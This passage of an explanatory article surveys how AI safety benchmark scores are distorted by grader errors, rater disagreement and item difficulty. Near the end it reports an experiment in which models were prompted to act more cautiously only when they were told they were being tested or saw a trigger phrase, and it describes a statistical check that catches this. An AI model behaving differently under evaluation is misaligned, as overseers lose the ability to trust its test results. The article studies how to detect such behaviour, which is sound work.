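*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The study ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and compared four safety graders' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders often did little better than chance. HarmBench's own grader was right on 45 to 58 percent of replies to direct requests, depending on the model. The graders were sometimes wrong even when they were nearly unanimous.

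However, the sample was unusually hard. People labeled only responses that another automatic grader had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that make up most of an ordinary test and that any grader should get right, so the near-chance accuracy applies to borderline cases. The design also can't show how much harmful content was missed by the grader that flagged them.

The study finds that false alarms are a serious problem for attack tests that allow many attempts. One method, Best-of-N, can try a request up to 10,000 times and succeeds if the grader flags any reply as harmful. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless replies, 1,000 such replies have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison, correcting for false alarms moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate among the attacks to the lowest.

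Errors may also cluster by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders are better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The study measured how consistent graders were with themselves and one another but had no human verdicts for comparison, so it doesn't show how often they were wrong. Still, a false-alarm rate measured on violent requests is probably a poor guide to how well graders judge investment advice.

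### When the grader treats two systems differently

Suppose two systems each fail 3 percent of the time, and the grader catches 95 percent of those failures. If the grader also wrongly flags 2 percent of the first system's good replies and 6 percent of the second's, the systems score 95.2 and 91.3 percent. The gap of nearly 4 points comes entirely from the difference in wrongly flagged replies.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) used 60 prohibited questions, each in about 20 disguised versions, and scored the answers with an automatic grader. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that grader errors explained most of the difference. The errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models, and they typically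 occurred when a model declined or redirected a request in a nuanced way. For instance, when a landlord asked for a polite way to turn away families and disabled people, Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed, but the grader failed Opus 4 for listing lawful screening criteria and telling the landlord to apply them to everyone.

OpenAI didn't publish corrected scores, and a review of failures can't reveal unsafe replies that the grader wrongly passed. Still, the correction favored a competitor's models. The larger gap between these four models and the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remained clear.

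*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring the grader's error rates once and applying the same correction to every model can make such comparisons worse. The correction divides by $d-f$, so a weak grader magnifies any mismatch between the models. On a set of biology questions, one grader's value of $d-f$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. In the most severe case, a shared correction made the worse model appear better with high confidence. Fiedler advises checking the grader separately on each model before sharing a correction.

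### Two scores for the same conversations

The choice of grader can affect a score more than the choice of model. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on tau2-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and retail requests under a written policy. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final state of the database and any required actions with an answer key. Im also had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, read each transcript and decide whether the agent had succeeded.

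Native scoring and the language model agreed on 56.2 percent of the conversations. Native scoring passed 53 percent of them, and the language model passed 96 percent. When the language model judged a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time, so averaging repeated verdicts would not have helped.

To find out which method was right, Im and a colleague labeled 120 conversations and weighted the results to represent all 2,160. By their judgment, the agents mishandled about 43 percent of the tasks, and the language model detected only about one in 13 of those failures. The model's $d-f$ was about 0.04, so an error of one point in the observed failure rate would move the corrected rate by more than 20 points, making any correction unreliable.

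In 11 of the labeled conversations, the agent changed the database when the policy forbade it, for example by canceling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. As graders, GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed 6. When Im gave GPT-5.6 Sol the policy document, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct. A simple rule that compared whether a change was due with whether one occurred failed all 11 and only 2 of the 55.

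Native scoring was much closer to the human verdicts, but it still marked as failed about a fifth of the tasks that the annotators thought were handled correctly. If that rate held for better agents, an agent that satisfied the annotators every time would score about 80 percent. This estimate is rough because it comes from 120 conversations, and the two annotators initially disagreed about task success in 16 percent of them.

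## What does the score mean when qualified raters disagree?

When competent raters disagree about an item, an auditor can't fix its answer key the way they would fix an error, because there is no right answer to replace it with. Any system, however good, will lose points on such items. The number of points lost depends on how often raters disagree and on whether they disagree slightly about every item or completely about a few.

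### Why raters disagree

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them misreads the task or stops paying attention. Sometimes the rule is unclear, and two careful raters interpret it differently. Raters can also read the rule and the case the same way but have different values, so one sees harm where the other doesn't.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for each of these causes in DICES, a set of conversations in which users try to provoke a chatbot. In the part they used, 123 people judged whether the chatbot's reply was safe in each of 350 conversations, and safety experts gave a reference verdict. For each rater, the researchers worked out a short list of rules that predicted their verdicts, then looked for rules that didn't fit the experts' verdicts.

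Some raters mistakenly marked conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts counted a change of subject as safe, but the instructions didn't settle the point, so these raters' objection was reasonable. The researchers also compared the majority verdicts of demographic groups. When the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, college-educated raters called the reply unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less called it safe.

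The cause matters because the remedies differ. Training reduces slips and a better rule removes ambiguity, but if raters have different values, somebody has to decide whose judgment the answer key will follow. The causes also overlap. A developer writing a clear rule about changing the subject must decide whether a chatbot owes its users a correction, which is partly a question of values. No one knows how much of the disagreement in DICES comes from each cause. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which introduced the collection, reports many disagreements and says more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design.

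Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that the right way to treat disagreement between raters depends on the task. If two people count how often a name occurs in a document and get different totals, at least one of them has made a mistake, but if they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, both may be reporting their views accurately. Safety benchmarks contain items close to each of these extremes, and their scores often average them together.

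### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two raters judge 100 replies. Both call 80 of them safe and both call 6 unsafe. They disagree on the other 14, with each rater calling 7 unsafe that the other calls safe. Their raw agreement is 86 percent.

Much of that could be luck, since both raters call most replies safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $a$ with the agreement $a_c$ that two raters would reach if each gave the same proportion of "unsafe" verdicts but handed them out at random:

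$$\kappa = \frac{a - a_c}{1 - a_c}.$$

Each rater flags 13 replies, so $a_c = 0.87^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 0.774$ and $\kappa \approx 0.38$. If the raters had instead agreed on 43 safe and 43 unsafe replies, the raw agreement would still be 86 percent, but kappa would be 0.72. High agreement can go with a low kappa when one verdict is much more common than the other, which *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) lists among the known paradoxes of agreement statistics. The low kappa in the example is still informative, because both raters flagged only 6 of the 20 replies that at least one of them flagged.

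Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement to be expected if someone shuffled all the ratings at random. It gives 0.38 in the example, the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which a 1 and a 5 are further apart than a 4 and a 5. A negative alpha means that raters disagree more than they would after shuffling.

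For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the responses:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}.$$

Suppose two raters score the same three responses. One gives them 3, 4 and 5 points, and the other gives them 1, 2 and 3. They rank the responses identically, but the second rater is always two points stricter. The variance between responses is 1, the variance between raters is 2, and there is no residual variance, so the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is one-third. This form of the ICC counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement, which makes sense for a benchmark with a fixed pass mark.

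Kraus and Kroll advise researchers to report a chance-corrected statistic instead of raw agreement. That is good advice for judging raters, but a reader who wants to know the highest possible benchmark score needs raw agreement, because the score is also a raw percentage of matches with an answer key.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Take a yes/no item and a large pool of qualified raters, of whom a share $p$ takes the majority view. Suppose the key is the verdict of one rater picked at random. A system can do no better than to give the majority view, which matches the key with probability $p$. Two randomly picked raters agree if both take the majority view or both take the minority view, so their agreement is

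$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Publishers usually report $a$, whereas the ceiling is $p$. If every item is equally contested, solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

For agreement of 74 percent, which is about what OpenAI has reported for clinicians grading mental-health replies, the ceiling is about 85 percent.

But the same 74 percent agreement can come from a different set of items. Suppose raters split evenly on 52 percent of the items and are unanimous on the rest. Two raters then agree on half of those items and all of the others, or $0.26 + 0.48 = 0.74$. The ceiling on the score is also 74 percent, because no answer to an evenly split item has more than a 50 percent chance of matching the key.

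These two cases are the extremes. On any single item, $p$ exceeds $a$ by $(2p-1)(1-p)$, which is never negative, so the ceiling can't be lower than the agreement. The ceiling also can't be higher than the value from the square-root formula, because $a$ is a convex function of $p$, which means that for a given average $p$, agreement is lowest when all items are equally contested. A reader who knows only that raters agree 74 percent of the time can therefore place the ceiling between 74 and 85 percent. To narrow that range, the reader needs the votes on each item.

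What a score of 80 percent implies depends heavily on how disagreement is spread across the items. If all items are equally contested, the random-error formula for wrong keys applies, with $1-p$ in place of the share of wrong keys, and it implies that the system agrees with the majority on about 93 percent of the items. If raters split evenly on half the items, 80 percent is six points above the ceiling, so the system was either lucky or has the same habits as the particular raters who made the key.

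Benchmark builders often take the majority verdict of three raters, which matches the majority view of the whole pool with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.8$ this is 0.896, so the ceiling rises from 80 to about 90 percent. For the two sets of items with 74 percent agreement, larger panels have very different effects:

| Key | Ceiling if every item is equally contested | Ceiling if 52% are coin flips and the rest unanimous |
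|---|---|---|
| One rater | 85% | 74% |
| Majority of three | 94% | 74% |
| Majority of five | 97% | 74% |

Adding raters to a panel helps when the pool has a real majority, but the improvement can be slow. If the pool splits 60 to 40, a panel of three finds the majority view 65 percent of the time, and a panel of eleven still misses it about a quarter of the time. A larger panel can raise the ceiling, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement among raters. At $p = 0.8$, a fifth of the pool still rejects the verdict in the answer key.

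### Taking out the slips

The formulas so far treat every vote as the rater's considered opinion. If some votes are slips, raters look more divided than they are and the estimated ceiling is too low. To correct for this, *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring systems against the verdict each rater would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering earlier answers.

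To estimate how often a vote differs from that settled opinion, they used cases in which the same person had judged the same item twice. If a vote is a slip with probability $f$, two votes by one person conflict with probability $2f(1-f)$, which is also the chance that two raters disagree in the ceiling calculation, with $f$ in place of $1-p$. In one group of contested comments from Jigsaw, a large collection of online comments rated for toxicity, people contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time. That gives an $f$ of 17.6 percent. The share of raters whose settled opinion is "toxic" is then

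$$p^* = \frac{v - f}{1 - 2f},$$

where $v$ is the share who voted "toxic." A vote of 60 to 40 becomes about 65 to 35, so most of the split survives the correction.

Gordon and colleagues then calculated the score of an imaginary system that always gives the majority verdict. Against a majority-vote key, it would score 100. Against the raters' individual opinions, it scored as follows:

| Task | All votes counted | Estimated slips removed |
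|---|---|---|
| Choosing the meaning of a word | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Naming the object in an image | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Rating adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Judging the credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |

On the adult-content task, a score of 80 percent against individual raters would be the best we could expect from any system. The credibility figure comes from only 50 articles and depends heavily on how many votes were accidental errors.

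The toxicity test used a different measure, ROC AUC, the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. A real model scored 0.973 against the majority key but 0.726 against individual opinions, close to the ceiling of 0.734 set by the imaginary system.

The correction is only approximate. For toxicity, a second way of estimating slips gave a ceiling of 0.806 instead of 0.734. When Gordon and colleagues checked the method on comments that some raters had judged at least three times, it closed only about 27 percent of the gap between accuracy measured against single votes and accuracy measured against the raters' usual verdicts. The models in the study are long out of date, but better models don't raise the ceilings, because those depend on the raters.

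### When the raters are psychiatrists

Most of those raters were crowd workers, and trained professionals might agree more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this in mental health. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message, producing 360 responses.

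Three certified psychiatrists rated every response without knowing which model had written it. They rated eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm, on five-point scales with a written description for each point. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes going over the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

| Quality | ICC for a single rater |
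|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 0.256 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 0.295 |

With all eight qualities pooled, the ICC for a single psychiatrist's ratings was 0.269, which is poor by a common rule of thumb that sets the cutoff at 0.40. Differences between responses accounted for only about 27 percent of the variance in the ratings. The ICC for the average of all three psychiatrists was 0.525. The standard formula for averaging raters implies that about nine such psychiatrists would be needed to pass 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability.

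A low ICC can also arise because the responses hardly differ, much as kappa falls when nearly every reply is safe. This probably explains part of the result for harm, since one psychiatrist's ratings on the two harm scales averaged 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5, which leaves little room for variation. The disagreement in points was moderate, with ratings of suicide-related responses differing from the mean of the three raters by an average of 0.60 points.

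Still, that distance was among the largest in the study. Responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations had nearly the same distance, 0.60, and responses about self-harm were next at 0.57. Responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had the lowest, 0.46. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95 percent interval runs from 0.02 to 0.26 points), but it is not large. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive a model should be in a crisis.

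The psychiatrists differed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the limits of an AI system. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Expert A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. Alpha for this quality was −0.203, which the study describes as one rater scoring high when the others scored low. A simpler explanation is that the two experts used different parts of the scale. Expert C gave a 2 to 96 percent of the responses that Expert A gave a 4, hardly more than the 92 percent across all responses.

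If a benchmark used these ratings with a pass mark of 3, the models would score 100 percent on boundaries with Expert A as the rater and at most 8 percent with Expert C. If the key were the majority verdict of the three, Expert B would decide it on those 332 responses, because A and C would give opposite verdicts.

In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their standards. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was satisfied with its boundaries if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried about replies so cold that the person would close the chat. Expert C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances, which a model can't know, and gave a high mark for boundaries only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI,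 not a professional.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that more training or discussion would not settle such differences, because an expert would have to give up a defensible clinical outlook. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." This seems only half right for boundaries. A developer could write a rule on whether a response must disclose that it comes from an AI, and all three psychiatrists could apply it. They would still disagree about whether the rule was good, but the benchmark would have a clear answer key. It is much harder to imagine such a rule for how directive to be with a suicidal user.

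The study has only three raters, all trained in the United States. Each rated every response once, so the study can't show how often the psychiatrists would have contradicted themselves, and some of the apparent differences in outlook may be ordinary inconsistency. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found a different pattern in a benchmark for medical AI. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation, while 81.8 percent was specific to individual cases, and medical specialty and the benchmark's own category labels didn't help explain that part. The results may differ because HealthBench physicians judge whether a response meets a specific criterion, which leaves less room for a rater's general outlook than a five-point scale for empathy does.

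### How many raters does an item need?

If raters disagree this much, a benchmark with one to three raters per item may give a different result when repeated with new raters. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports how Google tried to find the best balance between more items and more raters per item when the total number of ratings is fixed. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) gives the full analysis. The team simulated pairs of models using real ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety, including those in DICES, and made one model in each pair slightly worse. They varied the number of items and the number of raters per item to see which combinations let a statistical test detect the difference.

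The usual one to five raters per item were often too few. A benchmark often needed more than ten to capture the range of opinion on an item. If the aim was only to measure how often a model matches the majority verdict, adding items was generally better than adding raters. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

That simulation treated the ratings of each item as independent. In practice the same people rate many items, so one strict rater can shift many keys at once, and the usual calculation overstates how much evidence there is. (Related items cause a similar problem for the margin of error.) Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) kept track of who had rated what in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one of their tests on DICES, they randomly changed 30 percent of a model's responses, which lowered its accuracy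 against the majority verdict by about 15 points. Detecting even this large a difference took 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters for each of 125 conversations.

Measures that compare the whole spread of votes needed only 1,000 ratings, from 100 raters on each of 10 conversations. But ten conversations can't cover many kinds of harm, so a benchmark built this way would measure opinion precisely on a very narrow range of subjects. On a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, the accuracy measure needed 2,500 ratings, up from 500, once the researchers accounted for the batches.

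### Different benchmarks, different rules

Language models now do much of the rating, and they disagree too. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the samples. If raters disagree on 20 percent of yes/no items, the ceiling on a score measured against a single rater's labels is between 80 and 89 percent. Some of the disagreements were surely the models' errors, so this range doesn't give the ceiling for qualified human raters. The researchers suspect that people would disagree even more, but they didn't test this.

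BeaverTails provides labels without detailed instructions for applying them, which probably increased disagreement among its raters. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) combined seven safety benchmarks into one test in which a system either flags an item or doesn't, and found that they define "unsafe" differently. WildGuard labels the user's prompt, BeaverTails labels the prompt and response together, ToxiGen labels statements about social groups, and Ethics labels whether an action is immoral. If a user asks how to build a bomb and the model refuses, the correct label is "unsafe" for the prompt and "safe" for the response. Some DICES raters judged one in place of the other. A content filter that follows one rule perfectly will lose points on a benchmark that uses the other, even if everyone agrees about the facts and values involved.

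Hu kept each benchmark's own labels instead of applying one policy to all of them. Two newer language models then relabeled 150 items from six of the benchmarks, this time with the policy provided, to check that the labels had carried over correctly. Their kappas with the existing labels were 0.89 and 0.87, which on a balanced sample means raw agreement of about 94 percent. The models and items differed from those in the BeaverTails comparison, but the contrast suggests that clear rules remove much of the disagreement.

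Benchmark builders can also raise agreement by leaving out difficult cases. For the ToxiGen items, Hu used statements that people had rated 1, 2, 4 or 5 for toxicity and excluded those rated 3. This makes the answer key less ambiguous and raises the highest achievable score, but a moderator in real use will encounter many statements that people would rate 3.

### One key or all the votes?

The main argument for a single key is that a policy has to apply to everyone in the same way. A platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, and somebody has to decide which is correct. Gordon and colleagues accept this. Their method still has the system make one decision per item, and changes only whose opinions that decision is compared with. A single key also makes it easier to compare models. Some disagreement isn't worth preserving because it comes from slips, which don't reflect raters' values.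 Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, clear instructions and short sessions to reduce them.

Critics object mainly to setting the answer key by majority vote. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point out that the people a hateful statement targets may be a small fraction of the raters. If one rater in ten belongs to the targeted group, that person's objection can be outvoted nine to one, even though it may be the best evidence of whether the statement offends that group. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES each considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority had passed. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging experts' ratings is itself a policy choice and can produce a standard that none of the experts holds.

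Defenders of a single answer key can argue that when raters disagree, the developer should consult the people affected, set a clearer policy, and train raters to apply it. This is a strong argument where a rule can be written, as with disclaimers. But strict rules can also make raters agree on classifications that make little sense. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose detailed coding scheme got raters to agree, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

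Instructions also affect what raters notice. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 5,372 comments that raters left on AI-generated images. Many comments raised concerns, such as distorted faces or red paint that looked like blood, that fell outside the official categories of harm, and the guidelines influenced which images people flagged. High agreement after training may therefore show that raters have learned the instructions, not that they would have reached the same verdicts without them.

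Keeping every vote has its own problem, which is that the slips stay in along with the sincere opinions. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, propose a compromise. They note that when a key rests on a margin of one vote, removing one rater can flip it, and enough such flips can change which of two systems ranks higher. Their method estimates how strict and how reliable each rater is, then gives a response partial credit according to how likely it is to be correct. For example, suppose three raters are each right 80 percent of the time, and good and bad responses are equally common. If two raters pass a response and one fails it, the chance that it is good is

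$$\frac{0.8^2 \times 0.2}{0.8^2 \times 0.2 + 0.2^2 \times 0.8} = 0.8,$$

so it earns 0.8 points instead of 1. This makes scores less sensitive to the choice of raters. But the calculation assumes that every response has a true level of quality that raters perceive more or less accurately. In Jafari's study, it would have to treat the psychiatrists' different outlooks as different patterns of error. It is a good remedy for slips and uneven strictness, and a poor one for differences of value.

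The case for a single answer key seems stronger when a benchmark tests compliance with a written policy, provided the key is set by whoever is responsible for the policy rather than by a vote. The raters' votes are still useful because they show where the policy is unclear or where many people reject it. Jafari and colleagues would have experts state their clinical outlook before rating, so that readers could see the ratings for each outlook separately. They would also treat strong disagreement as a reason to send similar cases to a person when the system is in use.

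Publishing the raters' votes along with the answer key takes little effort and can greatly change what a score means. Suppose raters are unanimous on 700 of a benchmark's 1,000 items and divided on the other 300. One system passes 680 of the unanimous items and 120 of the divided ones. Another passes 560 and 240. Both score 80 percent, but the first fails about 3 percent of the unanimous items and the second fails 20 percent.

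## Does it matter which items were missed?

Systems with equal scores can also miss items of very different difficulty. A test might have 800 blunt requests for harmful help, which most models refuse, and 200 requests hidden in long fictional dialogues, which most models comply with. System A passes all the blunt requests and fails all the disguised ones. System B passes 640 of the blunt requests and 160 of the disguised ones, so it fails a fifth of each kind. Both score 80 percent. On a new test, A would score 50 percent if the two kinds were equally common and 100 percent if all the requests were blunt. B would score 80 percent in both cases.

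The developers would also have different work to do. A's developer can train A on disguised requests, while B's developer has to find out why B sometimes helps with a plainly harmful request.

### A formula for difficulty

Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, puts systems and items on one scale. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that a system passes an item as

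$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination. "Ability" means a tendency to do whatever the benchmark rewards, such as refusing harmful requests. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of passing. Discrimination is how sharply that chance rises as ability increases.

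An 80 percent chance is odds of 4 to 1, so $a(\theta-b)$ must equal $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If $a=1$, a system with an ability of 1 scores 80 percent on items of difficulty −0.39, 50 percent on items of difficulty 1, and 20 percent on items of difficulty 2.39:

| Ability of the system | Items at −0.39 | Items at 1 | Items at 2.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
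| 2.39 | 94% | 80% | 50% |

A score therefore depends on both the system and the test. In the table, two systems of quite different ability score 80, and the middle system's developer could report an 80 or a 20 depending on which items it picked.

With a discrimination of 3, the middle system would score 98.5, 50 and 1.5 percent. It would pass nearly everything below its level and fail nearly everything above it, much like System A. System B fits the formula badly because its chance of passing doesn't depend on difficulty.

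Researchers estimate these numbers by running many systems on the same items and finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain the passes and misses. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they usually set the average system's ability near 0 and the typical spread of abilities at 1. A difficulty of 2.39 then means that the item is hard for these systems, and a different set of systems would give a different figure.

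Stanford AIMS Lab fitted a simpler version, with equal discrimination for all items, to the results of 81 models on HarmBench's 400 items. It held back a fifth of the results to check the fit. The fitted formula gave a random pass from that fifth a higher probability of passing than a random miss 92 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the time on XSTest. Misses on these tests are thus fairly predictable from the model's ability and the item's difficulty.

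### Three patterns in eight benchmarks

In the largest study of this kind, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. They removed unanswered items and items on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067. They then fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, which gave each model up to eight ability estimates.

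They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could produce the observed correlations, on the 134 models with complete results. One trait explained 47 percent of the variation between models, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. The researchers named the three after the benchmarks in each group:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks grade replies |
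|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, and OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Classifier or text-similarity model |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlates with both at between −0.67 and −0.77, so a model that does well on HarmBench usually does badly on OR-Bench-Hard. Truthfulness scores have almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01), while contextual harm scores have a moderate one (0.65).

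The factor names are the researchers' interpretation, and two of the groupings are odd. Do-Not-Answer, which tests refusal of harmful requests, is grouped with TruthfulQA, and AdvBench, another refusal test, is grouped with a health benchmark. The grading method may explain this, since the three groups coincide with three ways of grading, shown in the last column of the table. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide some support for it in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format and grading method predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did.

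A difference in grading method can't explain the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because language models grade both HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard. Desai and colleagues also found a strong inverse relation between the two behaviors. The number of factors is less certain, since some statistical checks indicated two and others three. The safest conclusion is that one trait isn't enough to explain the scores.

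### One average for several behaviors

An average that includes several similar benchmarks counts the same behavior several times. Suppose a strict model scores 95 on each of three benchmarks that reward refusal and 35 on OR-Bench-Hard, while a balanced model scores 80 on all four. Both average 80. If the evaluator keeps only one of the three refusal benchmarks, the strict model's average falls to 65 and the balanced model's stays at 80.

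An average can also cancel out differences between benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.56 between the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and TruthfulQA, so models that score higher on one tend to score lower on the other. Across all eight benchmarks, the average correlation between pairs was only 0.10. When the researchers reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that needless refusal raised the score, its average with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench became much easier to reproduce from a few items. But that average measures strictness, which few people would want to maximize.

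Low correlation among the parts of a composite score isn't always a flaw. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that needn't be correlated. A safety index can likewise combine refusal and helpfulness because both matter, provided its publisher also reports the separate scores.

Benchmarks with the same label can also rank models differently. In Desai and colleagues' data, rankings on different tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero. This may be because a word like "bias" covers several things. A buyer can't assume that one test of bias can replace another, though the researchers don't conclude that the tests are badly built.

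*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 models ranked on three safety benchmarks for agents. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored highest on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. It scored lowest on one measure from R-Judge, in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are harmful, because it recognized only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless.

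Models that refuse more unsafe requests usually refuse more safe ones too, but a new model can improve on both. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals, a combination that greater strictness alone would not achieve.

### Surprising misses

A strong system should seldom miss easy items. If it misses them while passing much harder ones, the formula assigns its whole pattern of results a low probability, even if its score is ordinary. Testing experts check for such unlikely patterns to look for cheating or careless answers, and call this a person-fit check.

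To test the check on models that behave differently under evaluation, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction covered every item, and in others it covered only the model's weakest category of harm or items with a trigger phrase. The check flagged 90 percent of the runs limited to one category and 97 percent of those with a trigger, but only 35 percent of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout. It also flagged 10 percent of ordinary models, a rate the researchers had chosen in advance. A model that is cautious on every item looks like an ordinary strict model, so detecting the change requires a record of its earlier results. When the researchers compared each model with its earlier ability, they caught 84 percent of the runs with caution throughout.

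There were only about 30 runs of each kind, and the models were following a prompt. A model trained to evade the check would probably be harder to catch.

In the same study, a 40-item test could not separate 41 of 8,911 pairs of models by ability on any benchmark. Yet the two models in a typical one of those pairs got different results on 1,052 items, about a fifth of the suite. Some of that difference is random variation. When the researchers reran the same models, a typical model's results changed on 25 percent of TruthfulQA items but only 2.8 percent of Do-Not-Answer items.

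### Shorter tests

Some items reveal much more than others about a given system. Under the formula, an item's information, which is a measure of how much it narrows the estimate of ability, is

$$I = a^2P(1-P).$$

With $a=1$, an item that a system has an even chance of passing provides 0.25 units of information. An item that it passes 98 percent of the time provides about 0.02, so it takes nearly 13 of these to provide as much information as the first. An adaptive test therefore chooses each new item to suit the ability estimated from the answers so far.

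Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose items using some of their models and tested the selection on the others. With about ten adaptively chosen items, they could estimate a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34 percent less error than with ten random items. They also built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three factors. The test for refusal strictness had about a quarter less error than 25 random items, but the test for contextual harm had hardly any less. By 50 items, random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

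Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used the same formula on six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models each. Six adaptively chosen items from the 5,694 in AIR-Bench 2024 produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On the five benchmarks where adaptive testing reached a correlation of 0.90, it needed 80 to 99.9 percent fewer items than the full benchmark.

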